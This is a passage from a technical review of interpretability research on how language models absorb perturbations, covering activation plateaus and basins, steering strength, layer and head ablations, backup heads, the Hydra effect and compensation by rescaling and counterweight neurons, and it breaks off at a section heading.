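An exponent of 2 cannot single out the many directions that superposition requires, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that it fails even without superposition. Suppose two perpendicular features have sensitivities of 4 and 1. A push of length 1 along an equal mixture of the two scores (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, while the same push along the weaker feature scores 1. The model would then respond more strongly to a meaningless mixture than to a real feature. If both sensitivities were 1, every direction would score 1, so the features would not stand out.

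An exponent above 2 makes feature-by-feature correction possible but doesn't guarantee it. At p = 4, the same mixture scores (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25, which is still higher than the weaker feature's score. Real sensitivities differ even more, by a factor of up to about 70 when the researchers measured the output by KL divergence. An exponent of 2.3 therefore doesn't show that every feature gets through more easily than every mixture.

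The method was tested on an artificial network whose true features are known. The network removes noise from its input and has 1,024 neurons and four to sixteen times as many features, two of which are active at a time. Pushes along its true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. In one version, the plateau ended at a displacement of 4.1 to 4.3 along a single feature, 4.7 along an even mixture of features and 5.9 along a random direction.

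Directions that overlapped the true features by about 0.8 gave lower exponents, between 2.3 and 2.6. The contrastive directions in language models could likewise overlap only partly with features that have a higher exponent. The comparison is loose, however, because this network's connections are random and the researchers tuned only two overall scaling factors instead of training it in the ordinary way. They put little weight on the exact exponents.

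They also accept that plateaus may reflect some other robustness that models learn in training and be unrelated to error correction. The preference for certain directions would remain, but its cause would be unknown. The exponent p also cannot identify features. In preliminary tests, they searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Basins on a circle

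Finlayson and colleagues studied the alternative explanation, a general pull back towards natural activations, by rotating an activation through 360° at constant length. They ran every point through a block of layers and measured how far the output moved per degree. The layers squeeze neighbouring points together where this distance is small and pull them apart where it is large, so a basin is a stretch of small movements between two stretches of large ones.

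In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, both natural activations and artificial activations with the same mean and covariance lie in such basins. They differ along a circle through two activations, over several layers. Between two natural activations, there is a stretch where the output changes quickly, like the jump between stable regions, while two artificial activations generally share a basin.

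The height of this barrier separates natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of artificial activation. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Natural activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones shrink at many layers, which can only happen if a layer's output points partly against its input. This shrinkage fades over later layers, and Finlayson and colleagues interpret it as a return to natural regions.

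Some of these experiments removed all context except the marker that opens a text, so attention could draw only on that marker and the current token. This isolates the MLPs, and the growth in length looked similar with the context in place. But removing the context also rules out recovery that depends on earlier tokens, so the basins describe only part of how an intact model can respond to a perturbation.

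### Steering as movement between basins

If natural activations lie in separate basins, a steering vector should do little until it carries an activation across a barrier. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with the English-to-Chinese steering vector mentioned earlier, which is the difference between Llama 3.1's average layer-16 activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia. English, Chinese and Greek activations each had their own basin, and the English one was the largest. When they removed the context and rotated an activation along the steering direction, the most likely next token switched from English to Chinese between the English and Chinese basins.

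This suggests choosing the steering strength separately for each token, by stopping where the speed is lowest in the neighbouring basin. They compared this adaptive method with the plain vector, with a fixed strength tuned on Wikipedia, and with an oracle that tries many strengths for each token and keeps the best. Each test used 10,000 English tokens. The table gives the share of cases in which the most likely next token was Chinese and the share in which it was clearly not Chinese, leaving out neutral tokens such as punctuation.

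| Steering strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The adaptive method does slightly better than the tuned strength on both kinds of text. The headline 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens is relative, from 8.2% to 6.6% on web text. On Wikipedia, the method closes only about a tenth of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle.

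They conclude that basins play an active part in the model's computation. The table supports a weaker claim, that the position of a basin helps predict a good steering strength. A basin is by definition a place where slightly more steering has little effect, so its centre would be a safe target even if nothing draws activations towards it.

Researchers usually steer a model towards refusing requests by adding a vector at every token. In their other example, Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response into the refusal basin, steering it more strongly than usual. The model refused, and the later tokens also fell into the refusal basin without being steered. The later layers did not dampen the perturbation, and the text that followed sustained its effect.

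### From a small push to a large one

Plateaus make it risky to predict the effect of a large change from the response to a tiny one. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such predictions work in Qwen3-32B, using questions from ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reading. An AI system had reworded each question with the aim of keeping its meaning. The model answered without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers tracked the difference between the right answer's logit and that of its strongest competitor.

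Across 601 rewordings, replacing the last token's activation at layer 54 of 64 with its value from the reworded question shifted the margin by 0.90 on average. Estimating this shift from the gradient, which describes the response to an infinitely small push, gave an error of 0.18, or about a fifth. Averaging the gradient along the path reduced the error to 0.13. Rewording the question itself shifted the margin by 1.15. The shift from replacing the activation differed from this by 0.39, because rewording also changes the earlier tokens that later layers read. So near the end of the model, local sensitivity predicts the effect of a finite change at one token fairly well, but predicts the effect of a change in the question less well.

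Hu and colleagues used a similar linear estimate from layer 32 to predict which rewordings would turn a right answer wrong on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68, while the model's original margin alone reached 0.87. The two tests differ in more than depth, but we would expect this pattern if the layers between layer 32 and the output dampen some perturbations and pass others on.

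They also took 187 cases where rewording an MMLU question had led to a wrong answer, and moved the layer 54 activation back towards its value on the original question by varying amounts.

| Share of the way back | Mean gain in margin | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 51% |
| 75% | 3.5 | 69% |
| 100% | 4.8 | 81% |

The margin rises almost in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a plateau. That fits the finding that plateaus take many layers to form, but averaging over 187 cases would also smooth out jumps that occur at different doses.

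The effect of a push depended on the layer, even when its length did not change. In 72 of these cases, a push of the same length towards the original activation raised the margin by 0.02 at layer 40 and by 0.47 at layer 54. Absorption may explain the difference, or the last token may not yet hold the relevant information at layer 40, so that correcting it there achieves little.

The direction of these pushes mattered as much as their size. In the same 72 cases, moving halfway back at layer 54 corrected 51% of the answers, while random pushes of equal length corrected 3%. The random directions were drawn evenly, which makes them a weak control because any other direction looks strong beside them. A later experiment on ReClor used a harder control. It adjusted the output of the attention part of layer 54, using either the question's own correction or one from another question with the same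 correct letter. The question's own correction fixed 16 of 37 wrong answers, while the borrowed ones fixed 10 in 148 attempts. The effective direction thus depended on the question and not only on the correct letter.

Only one of these experiments involved a chain of thought. Hu and colleagues kept a recorded chain of thought fixed, changed activations at the tokens where the model gives its answer, and checked whether the gradient predicted which way the answer's probability would move. The gradient predicted this correctly for 73 of 82 maths and health questions, but they chose this measure only after their planned test had failed.

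The rest of the evidence comes almost entirely from hidden states and next-token predictions, often on prompts of five or ten tokens perturbed at the last token. None of these experiments scores the answer a model reaches when it continues reasoning in writing after the perturbation.

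## Removing heads and layers

A language model often makes almost the same predictions after researchers delete one of its attention heads, or even a whole layer. The deleted part may have been redundant, meaning that another part carries the same information, or it may have done nothing. A single deletion cannot distinguish these cases, although many papers conclude from one that the part was redundant. Deleting two parts separately and then together gives much better evidence.

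### Units and blocks in image networks

Early evidence came from image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues set units to zero one by one in random order and tracked how fast accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised images with random labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Even among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that did worst.

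This robustness can have a sharp limit. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, which encourages a network to keep copies. When Morcos and colleagues trained networks on random labels with dropout, the networks kept their accuracy until the share of units deleted reached the share dropped in training, and then lost it quickly. They suggest that such a network makes only as many copies as training requires.

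They also found that a unit's responses are a poor guide to its importance. They measured the correlation between how selectively a unit responded to a single class of image and how much damage deleting the unit did. It was 0.095 in one network and −0.43 in another.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted larger parts. A residual network consists of blocks that each add their output to a running total, as the layers of a transformer do. With input y₀ and two blocks f₁ and f₂, the output is

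y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

Information can pass either through or around each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. In a network with 54 blocks, this usually made no noticeable difference, whereas deleting any layer of a 15-layer network without such bypasses reduced its accuracy to chance. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, the error rate was still around 20%, although only about a thousandth of the paths remained (the paper gives a millionth, but 2⁴⁴ divided by 2⁵⁴ is 1/1,024).

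Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are averaged. This would be a form of redundancy, but the result also has a simpler explanation. If each block changes the running total only slightly, deleting one is a small perturbation, which later blocks may absorb or may be too small to change the answer. The number of paths also can't explain why some blocks matter more than others, since deleting any block removes exactly half of the paths.

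### Deleting and swapping the layers of a language model

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer language model and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer caused an almost imperceptible rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this more widely, on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent layers, without retraining, and compared predictions on text from a million-token corpus. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

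Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the models' predictions, spreading them over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the later layers receive input unlike any they received in training. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions largely unchanged. GPT-2 was more robust in general, perhaps because it was trained with dropout or because its layers have fewer parameters, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

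These rates are per token. Over a long solution even rare changes add up, and in a mathematics problem one changed digit can make the answer wrong.

Later work has qualified the claim that layers are redundant. A successful swap shows that the order of two layers matters little, but both layers still run, so it does not show that the model could do without one of them. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, therefore compared swapping with replacement, which overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of another's. Replacement was at least as disruptive as swapping for every pair of layers tested, and in Pythia the gap between the two grew during training. In GPT-2 Medium, 98 of the 276 possible pairs passed a lenient replacement test, which required a KL divergence below 0.10. For the first two layers, the worse of the two possible replacements gave a KL divergence of 2.60.

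The two tests also differ in how well they identify layers that a model can do without. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by the swap test did several times less harm than deleting those chosen by the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did equally well. Choosing layers by activation similarity worked less well. When Garcia deleted the layer of Qwen3-8B that looked most dispensable by activation similarity, perplexity rose by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by the swap test.

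### Backup heads in the indirect-object task

Attention heads provide clearer evidence because researchers have worked out what some of them do. In the indirect-object task, a model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and writing the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this procedure to 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Some detect that "John" is repeated, and others use this to steer attention away from it. Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The intact model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

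Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes information about who should receive the drink. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the task to fail. Other heads now had a direct effect on the answer. The eight strongest are the backup heads mentioned earlier, which the researchers called "backup name movers".

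Before the knockout, only four of the eight backups behaved much like name movers. Two attended to both names equally, and two favoured John. The backups' contributions also changed when the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues measured one backup, head 6 in layer 10, and found that its direct contribution to the logit difference tripled from 0.07 to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. This is compensation rather than plain redundancy, since the backup's own contribution changed. This change does not show that damage triggers the response, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of the response to heads that already oppose each other in the intact model.

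### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured how this changed the logit of the model's most likely next token, relative to the average logit.

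For each layer they compared the direct effect of the replacement with its total effect, which is the change in the logit when later layers recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. If those layers depended on the missing information, the total effect should be larger than the direct effect. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, because later layers had made up part of the loss:

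total effect = direct effect + compensation

For middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Part of the compensation came from later attention layers. When the researchers replaced attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed more, and they named this the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token and lowered it less when the attention layer no longer raised it. An MLP that lowers the logit for "baseball" by less helps restore that logit without providing a second stored copy of the fact that Honus Wagner played baseball, so the 70% does not mean that the model stores 70% of the information elsewhere.

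At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how fully it compensated, and the fitted relationship implies that compensation was only partial at every layer after the thirteenth. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs. Removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because later layers build on its output. The last layers have few layers after them to compensate for their removal.

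Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout explains the backup heads in GPT-2. Chinchilla's developers didn't use dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for the effect, though it may strengthen it. Further training seems to strengthen the effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one of the name movers grew as the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the indirect-object task.

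*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also finds compensation in the Pythia, OPT and Llama families, but the amount varies. In a small Pythia model, the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copied tokens suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, there was hardly any suppression left to reduce. A model can therefore withstand several deletions but have little capacity left to compensate for the next one.

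### Testing for redundancy by removing parts together

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of what philosophers call preemption, which is related to overdetermination. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed.

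Ablating one part at a time relies on the same definition of a cause, so it can miss both kinds of backup, which removing the parts together exposes. Suppose removing part A lowers the correct answer's logit by 1, removing part B lowers it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 3.5. If their contributions were independent, removing both would lower it by only 1.5. The extra 2 is the overlap, the amount that either part can supply when the other is missing. Only A can supply another 1, and only B another 0.5. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by 1 while B is present, but by 3 once B is gone.

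| Relationship | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Excess over the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Overlapping | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Each needs the other | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Some papers interpret the sign the opposite way. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) tested groups of heads and MLP units in medical language models and describes a negative excess as redundancy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does the same for a transformer that classifies particle collisions. In that model, the damage from removing two heads separately added up to 2.24, but removing both together did only 0.73. Removing at least one of the heads alone must therefore have done more damage than removing both. Redundancy can't explain this, because removing a head and its spare copy should do more damage than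 removing just one of them. The two heads more likely work together, so that one is useless or even misleading without the other.

The choice of measure matters as much as the sign. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers removed 21 heads that favour the answer from general knowledge. Of the answers that this changed, 85.5% stayed the same when they removed any one of those heads alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was only 35.3%, and a single head produced 60.3% of the group's effect. The paper counts answers that no single removal changed as evidence of redundancy, but single removals still reduced the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 across the models tested. If ten heads each add 0.5 to a margin of 4, removing one leaves the answer unchanged and removing all ten reverses it,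 even if the heads do not overlap. The same caution applies to an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-2 still performed the indirect-object task well when any one MLP after the first was removed, but failed when all of them were removed together.

KL divergence can also make independent heads appear to overlap, because it grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If removing either of two independent heads shifts the same logit by the same small amount, removing both produces a KL divergence about twice the sum of the separate ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed ten heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The joint KL divergence was 0.96 times the sum for one type of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. The higher ratios may reflect overlap, but independent heads that push in similar directions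 could also produce them. The logit difference largely avoids this problem because it is nearly linear.

A positive excess in the logit difference is still not conclusive, because removing two parts may push the activations so far from their normal range that later layers fail for unrelated reasons. Removing A together with an unrelated part of similar size would help to rule this out. To distinguish redundancy from compensation, researchers must also check whether B's output changes when they remove only A, as the backup heads' output did.

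Finding the right parts to remove is harder still, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller notes that preempted causes are easier to find than simultaneous ones, because researchers can remove the parts they already know about and see what takes over. With simultaneous causes, they may have no known part to start from. Wang and colleagues added heads to the removed set one at a time, choosing each to widen the gap between the full model and their 26-head circuit. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something that their other tests had not revealed.

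Removing parts one at a time keeps the search for causes manageable, and some would accept missing a few causes in return. Mueller objects that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case single removals would systematically miss those kinds. One remedy is to activate a part when it is normally inactive. If this alone produces the behaviour, the part is a sufficient cause, even if removing it has no effect.

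### Deleting two parts and restoring one

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, combined removal and restoration in a design borrowed from genetics, where biologists disable a gene and then test whether putting it back restores the lost function. They deleted two parts of a language model, restored one from its saved activations and measured

recovery = 1 − (KL with one restored) / (KL with both deleted)

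This is equivalent to the joint-removal test, because restoring A leaves only B missing. In the worked example, measured in logits instead of KL divergence, restoring A reduces the effect of removal from 3.5 to 0.5, an 86% recovery. Restoring B reduces it to 1, a 71% recovery. The recoveries add up to 157% because the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 2 logits, which is 57% of 3.5.

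Peng and colleagues studied a transformer with four parallel residual streams per token instead of the usual one. Each layer read a weighted combination of the four streams and wrote its output back to all of them, and learned weights also mixed the streams with each other. No such model was publicly available, so they trained one with 781 million parameters. They deleted pairs of streams at each layer and averaged the recoveries over layers.

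| Pair of streams | Recovery with only the first restored | Recovery with only the second restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, since restoring either one recovers most of the output. They call streams 1 and 3 asymmetric because restoring stream 3 helps more, although the two streams have fairly similar activations. They found no pair that was enough only when both streams were restored.

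The recoveries are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. If two streams contributed equally and independently to the same logit, deleting both would cause about four times the KL divergence of deleting one, so restoring either would give a recovery of about 75%, close to the values for streams 0 and 2. This comparison is rough because KL divergence grows with the square of the change only when the change is small. The asymmetry between streams 1 and 3 could also arise just because stream 3 contributes more.

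The model passed the check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, too few for tests based on correct answers. This ruled out using a logit difference, which would have been easier to interpret. The researchers also froze the weights that mix the streams at their values from the intact run, so the model couldn't compensate for a lost stream by mixing the others differently. The experiment may therefore understate how well the model withstands losing a stream.

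## Is compensation triggered by damage or always at work?

In most of the cases of compensation that researchers have examined closely, the compensating part was already active before the damage. Compensation looks like a response to damage because researchers first noticed it by deleting part of a model and seeing other parts change. Some later parts counteract an earlier part's signal, and they do so less when an ablation removes that signal. Rescaling just before the output also makes up some of the loss. Neither process requires a way to detect damage, although no experiment has ruled out backups that stay idle until another part fails.

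The two explanations predict different responses as an experimenter gradually weakens a signal. If damage triggers compensation, a backup part should contribute nothing until the signal has weakened to some point. If compensation is always at work, a part that opposes the signal should already lower the right answer's logit in the intact model, and its opposition should shrink steadily as the signal weakens. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these cases because it compares the intact signal with only one altered version.

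### Compensation on ordinary text

Most early evidence came from narrow tasks such as choosing between two names. Rushing and Nanda instead ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its own training data. They replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output on other text, and compared the fall in the correct token's logit with the loss of the head's direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed compensation, in this model and in others from several families. The researchers usually focused on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, to avoid measuring noise.

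When researchers removed a head, compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. In Pythia-410M, one head's direct effect was substantial but had no clear relation to the effect of removing it. The researchers concluded that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

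### Rescaling before the output

Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. The divisor then falls to some smaller S', which enlarges all the logits. For a head with no later parts to respond to its removal, Rushing and Nanda derive

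change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 (with the average over all tokens set to zero), the head contributes 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets 0.29 of the 0.5 lost, with no other head or neuron involved.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating a head in the model's last layer, where no other head or MLP could respond, sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. The choice of replacement can therefore create apparent compensation by itself.

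They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, but they treat this figure as rough. They limited the share on each token to between 0% and 100%, which hides the tokens where rescaling made the loss worse. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the compensation, which is a different quantity.

Rescaling changes a logit difference much less than a single logit. It multiplies the right and wrong answers' logits by the same factor, so a 2% increase turns a margin of 3 into 3.06 and never changes which logit is higher. Experiments that measure a single logit therefore tend to find more compensation of this kind than experiments that measure a margin.

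### Neurons and heads that oppose the prediction

The other mechanism is erasure, in which a later part cancels some of what an earlier part wrote. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by contributing −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If an experimenter removes the head, the neuron's response disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Compared with the head's direct effect of x, this looks like 0.7x of compensation, even though no other part has started doing what the head did.

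Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and, on each token, looked for the neuron that compensated most. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the removal. In Llama-7B, on over 40% of the selected tokens, the top neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

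Picking out the largest of 11,008 changes exaggerates how much one neuron matters, because many others shifted slightly, some in each direction, and partly cancelled out. The neurons that compensated also varied with the text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens where compensation was greatest.

An attention head in GPT-2 small is a clearer example. McDougall and colleagues (2023), whose work Ahmad and colleagues summarise, showed that head 7 in layer 10 suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, a behaviour known as copy suppression. In the indirect-object task, the name movers promote the right answer, "Mary", and this head suppresses it. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less.

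Rushing and Nanda also suggest a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft prediction that it receives as input. An earlier head might write a signal that a name needs copying, and the first capable head would copy it and signal that the copying is done. If an ablation removes that head, the original signal remains and a later head copies the name instead. Two experiments support this. GPT-2's backup heads started copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive, and a head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less when three times its own output was added to its input. However, Rushing and Nanda observed informally that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to trigger compensation, and they consider the hypothesis speculative.

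### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation comes mainly from opposition already present in the intact model. To test this, they varied the strength of a signal and measured how later parts of the model responded at each strength.

Four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Pairs were kept only if the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. The quantity measured was the margin between the logits for "true" and "false" at the answer token.

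In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carried much of this verdict, which they call the core. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement, a' its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. They set the neuron to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − a')/2

The dose λ is 1 at the neuron's normal activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at its activation on the partner.

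This scale shows why standard ablations can be hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to zero corresponds to λ = −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a complete reversal. On the false statement, it corresponds to λ = 1.5 and strengthens the correct signal. Mean ablation averages near λ = 0, but a pair whose two activations are close can receive a large dose, up to 5.1 in either direction in these experiments. Resampling may leave the signal intact or reverse it, depending on which statement supplies the replacement. Uneven doses might therefore explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed, but nobody has tested this on ordinary text, which usually has no natural pairs of opposites.

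To measure a later part's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues use a nested intervention:

1. They set the core to dose λ and record the margin in favour of the right verdict.
2. They run the partner statement with its own core activation also set to dose λ, and save the later part's activation.
3. They return to the original statement, keep the core at dose λ, insert the saved activation and record the margin again.

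The later part's contribution, E, is the first margin minus the second. The part supports the right verdict when E is positive and opposes it when E is negative. Layers after that part can still respond, so E includes the part's indirect effects.

### How opposition can turn into support

Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, Ahmad and colleagues found that most later parts approximately follow

E(λ) = own + γλ

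Here "own" is what the part contributes from information it receives by other routes, and γ is its response to the core's signal. A part with negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with positive γ is called a relay.

In a simple example, a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3, the core contributes 5λ to the margin by itself, and nothing else affects the margin.

| Dose λ | Core alone | Counterweight, 1 − 3λ | Total margin |
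|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | −5 | 4 | −1 |

Removing the core's signal changes the counterweight's contribution from −2 to 1. The counterweight follows the same rule before and after, contributing 1 minus three times the core's signal, even though it appears to have switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Reversing the signal raises the contribution to 4, because opposing a reversed signal supports the right answer.

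The core lost a contribution of 5 when its signal disappeared, but the margin fell by only 2. Compensation accounts for the other 3, but it carries no information about which answer is right. At λ = 0, the counterweight's only remaining information about the right answer is in the contribution of 1 that it gets from elsewhere. As with the late MLPs in the Hydra effect, the compensation does not require a second stored copy.

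Intermediate doses can distinguish the counterweight from a part that jumps from −2 to 1 somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 0, since both produce the same values at those two endpoints. At λ = 1/2, the counterweight should contribute −0.5, whereas the part that jumps should contribute either −2 or 1.

### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues selected 97 directions in advance by searching the models' weights for directions that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. Most were the output directions of individual neurons, and the rest came from attention heads and combinations of neurons. Of the 81 that came late enough to respond to the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold.

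The lines were fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 and tested at 1/2 and −1/2. The typical error was 9% of the range of a direction's responses. The lines explained 65% of the variance at the new doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen.

This is good evidence that the average response is gradual. It doesn't show that the response is exactly linear, since joining the neighbouring measured points predicted the new results better. The response also levels off beyond λ = −1, so the law applies only within the fitted range. And even if a backup switched on at a different dose for each statement, the average over hundreds of statements could still form a smooth slope.

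Many counterweights also respond more weakly than the worked example suggests. Of the 53 directions whose contribution changed sign, only 21 did so before the core's signal was fully reversed. The others changed sign only at doses beyond what the paired statements produce. In Qwen, the most prominent counterweight still opposed the correct verdict at λ = −1. At the same dose in Gemma, the leading counterweight recovered 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. Replacing the activation of Llama's leading counterweight at that dose reduced the remaining margin on true statements by only 1.7%.

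The model's weights give some indication of how strongly a part will respond. Parts responded more when the directions they read were more closely aligned with the direction along which the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. This suggests that the connections exist before any ablation, but a backup triggered by a missing signal would also need to read that signal. The alignment doesn't show whether a part is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with the part's effect in the intact model as with γ.

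Rescaling cannot explain most of these responses. A positive scaling factor changes a contribution's size but not its sign. For three leading counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change and often pushed in the wrong direction. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because they deleted heads and measured a single logit. Ahmad and colleagues instead measured a margin and replaced one signal with another, which need not shorten the residual stream.

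### A few neurons with a large effect

The same experiments show how unevenly a model can distribute a signal. The table sums the margins on true and false statements and compares the intact model with one whose core takes its value from the partner statement.

| Model | Neurons in the core | Intact | Core reversed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 54% |
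| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 57% |

If influence were spread evenly across the hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons in each model, one or two of them would have almost none. These results rule out an even spread for this task. However, the percentages measure the effect of reversing the signal, not deleting it. If the margin falls steadily as the dose increases, deleting the signal would reduce it by about half as much, or roughly a quarter of the original effect.

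With the core reversed, the average margin still favoured the right verdict in all four models. It changed sign only at larger doses, somewhere between λ = −1 and λ = −3. The reversal cut the margin by more than half, but it might have seemed to do little if judged by accuracy alone. This was partly because the rest of the model still favoured the right answer.

These results come from one true-or-false judgement at a single token, without written reasoning. Choosing directions by vocabulary may also have affected the ratio of counterweights to relays. Later parts of the models responded similarly before instruction training, so that training did not create the effect. The researchers also disturbed the verdict with a separately trained perturbation, alone and combined with the swap. Of 31 directions tested under all three interventions, 15 came to support the verdict on both true and false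 statements under all three. The response is therefore not limited to swapping the core, but it depends partly on the intervention.

### Backup heads under the same test

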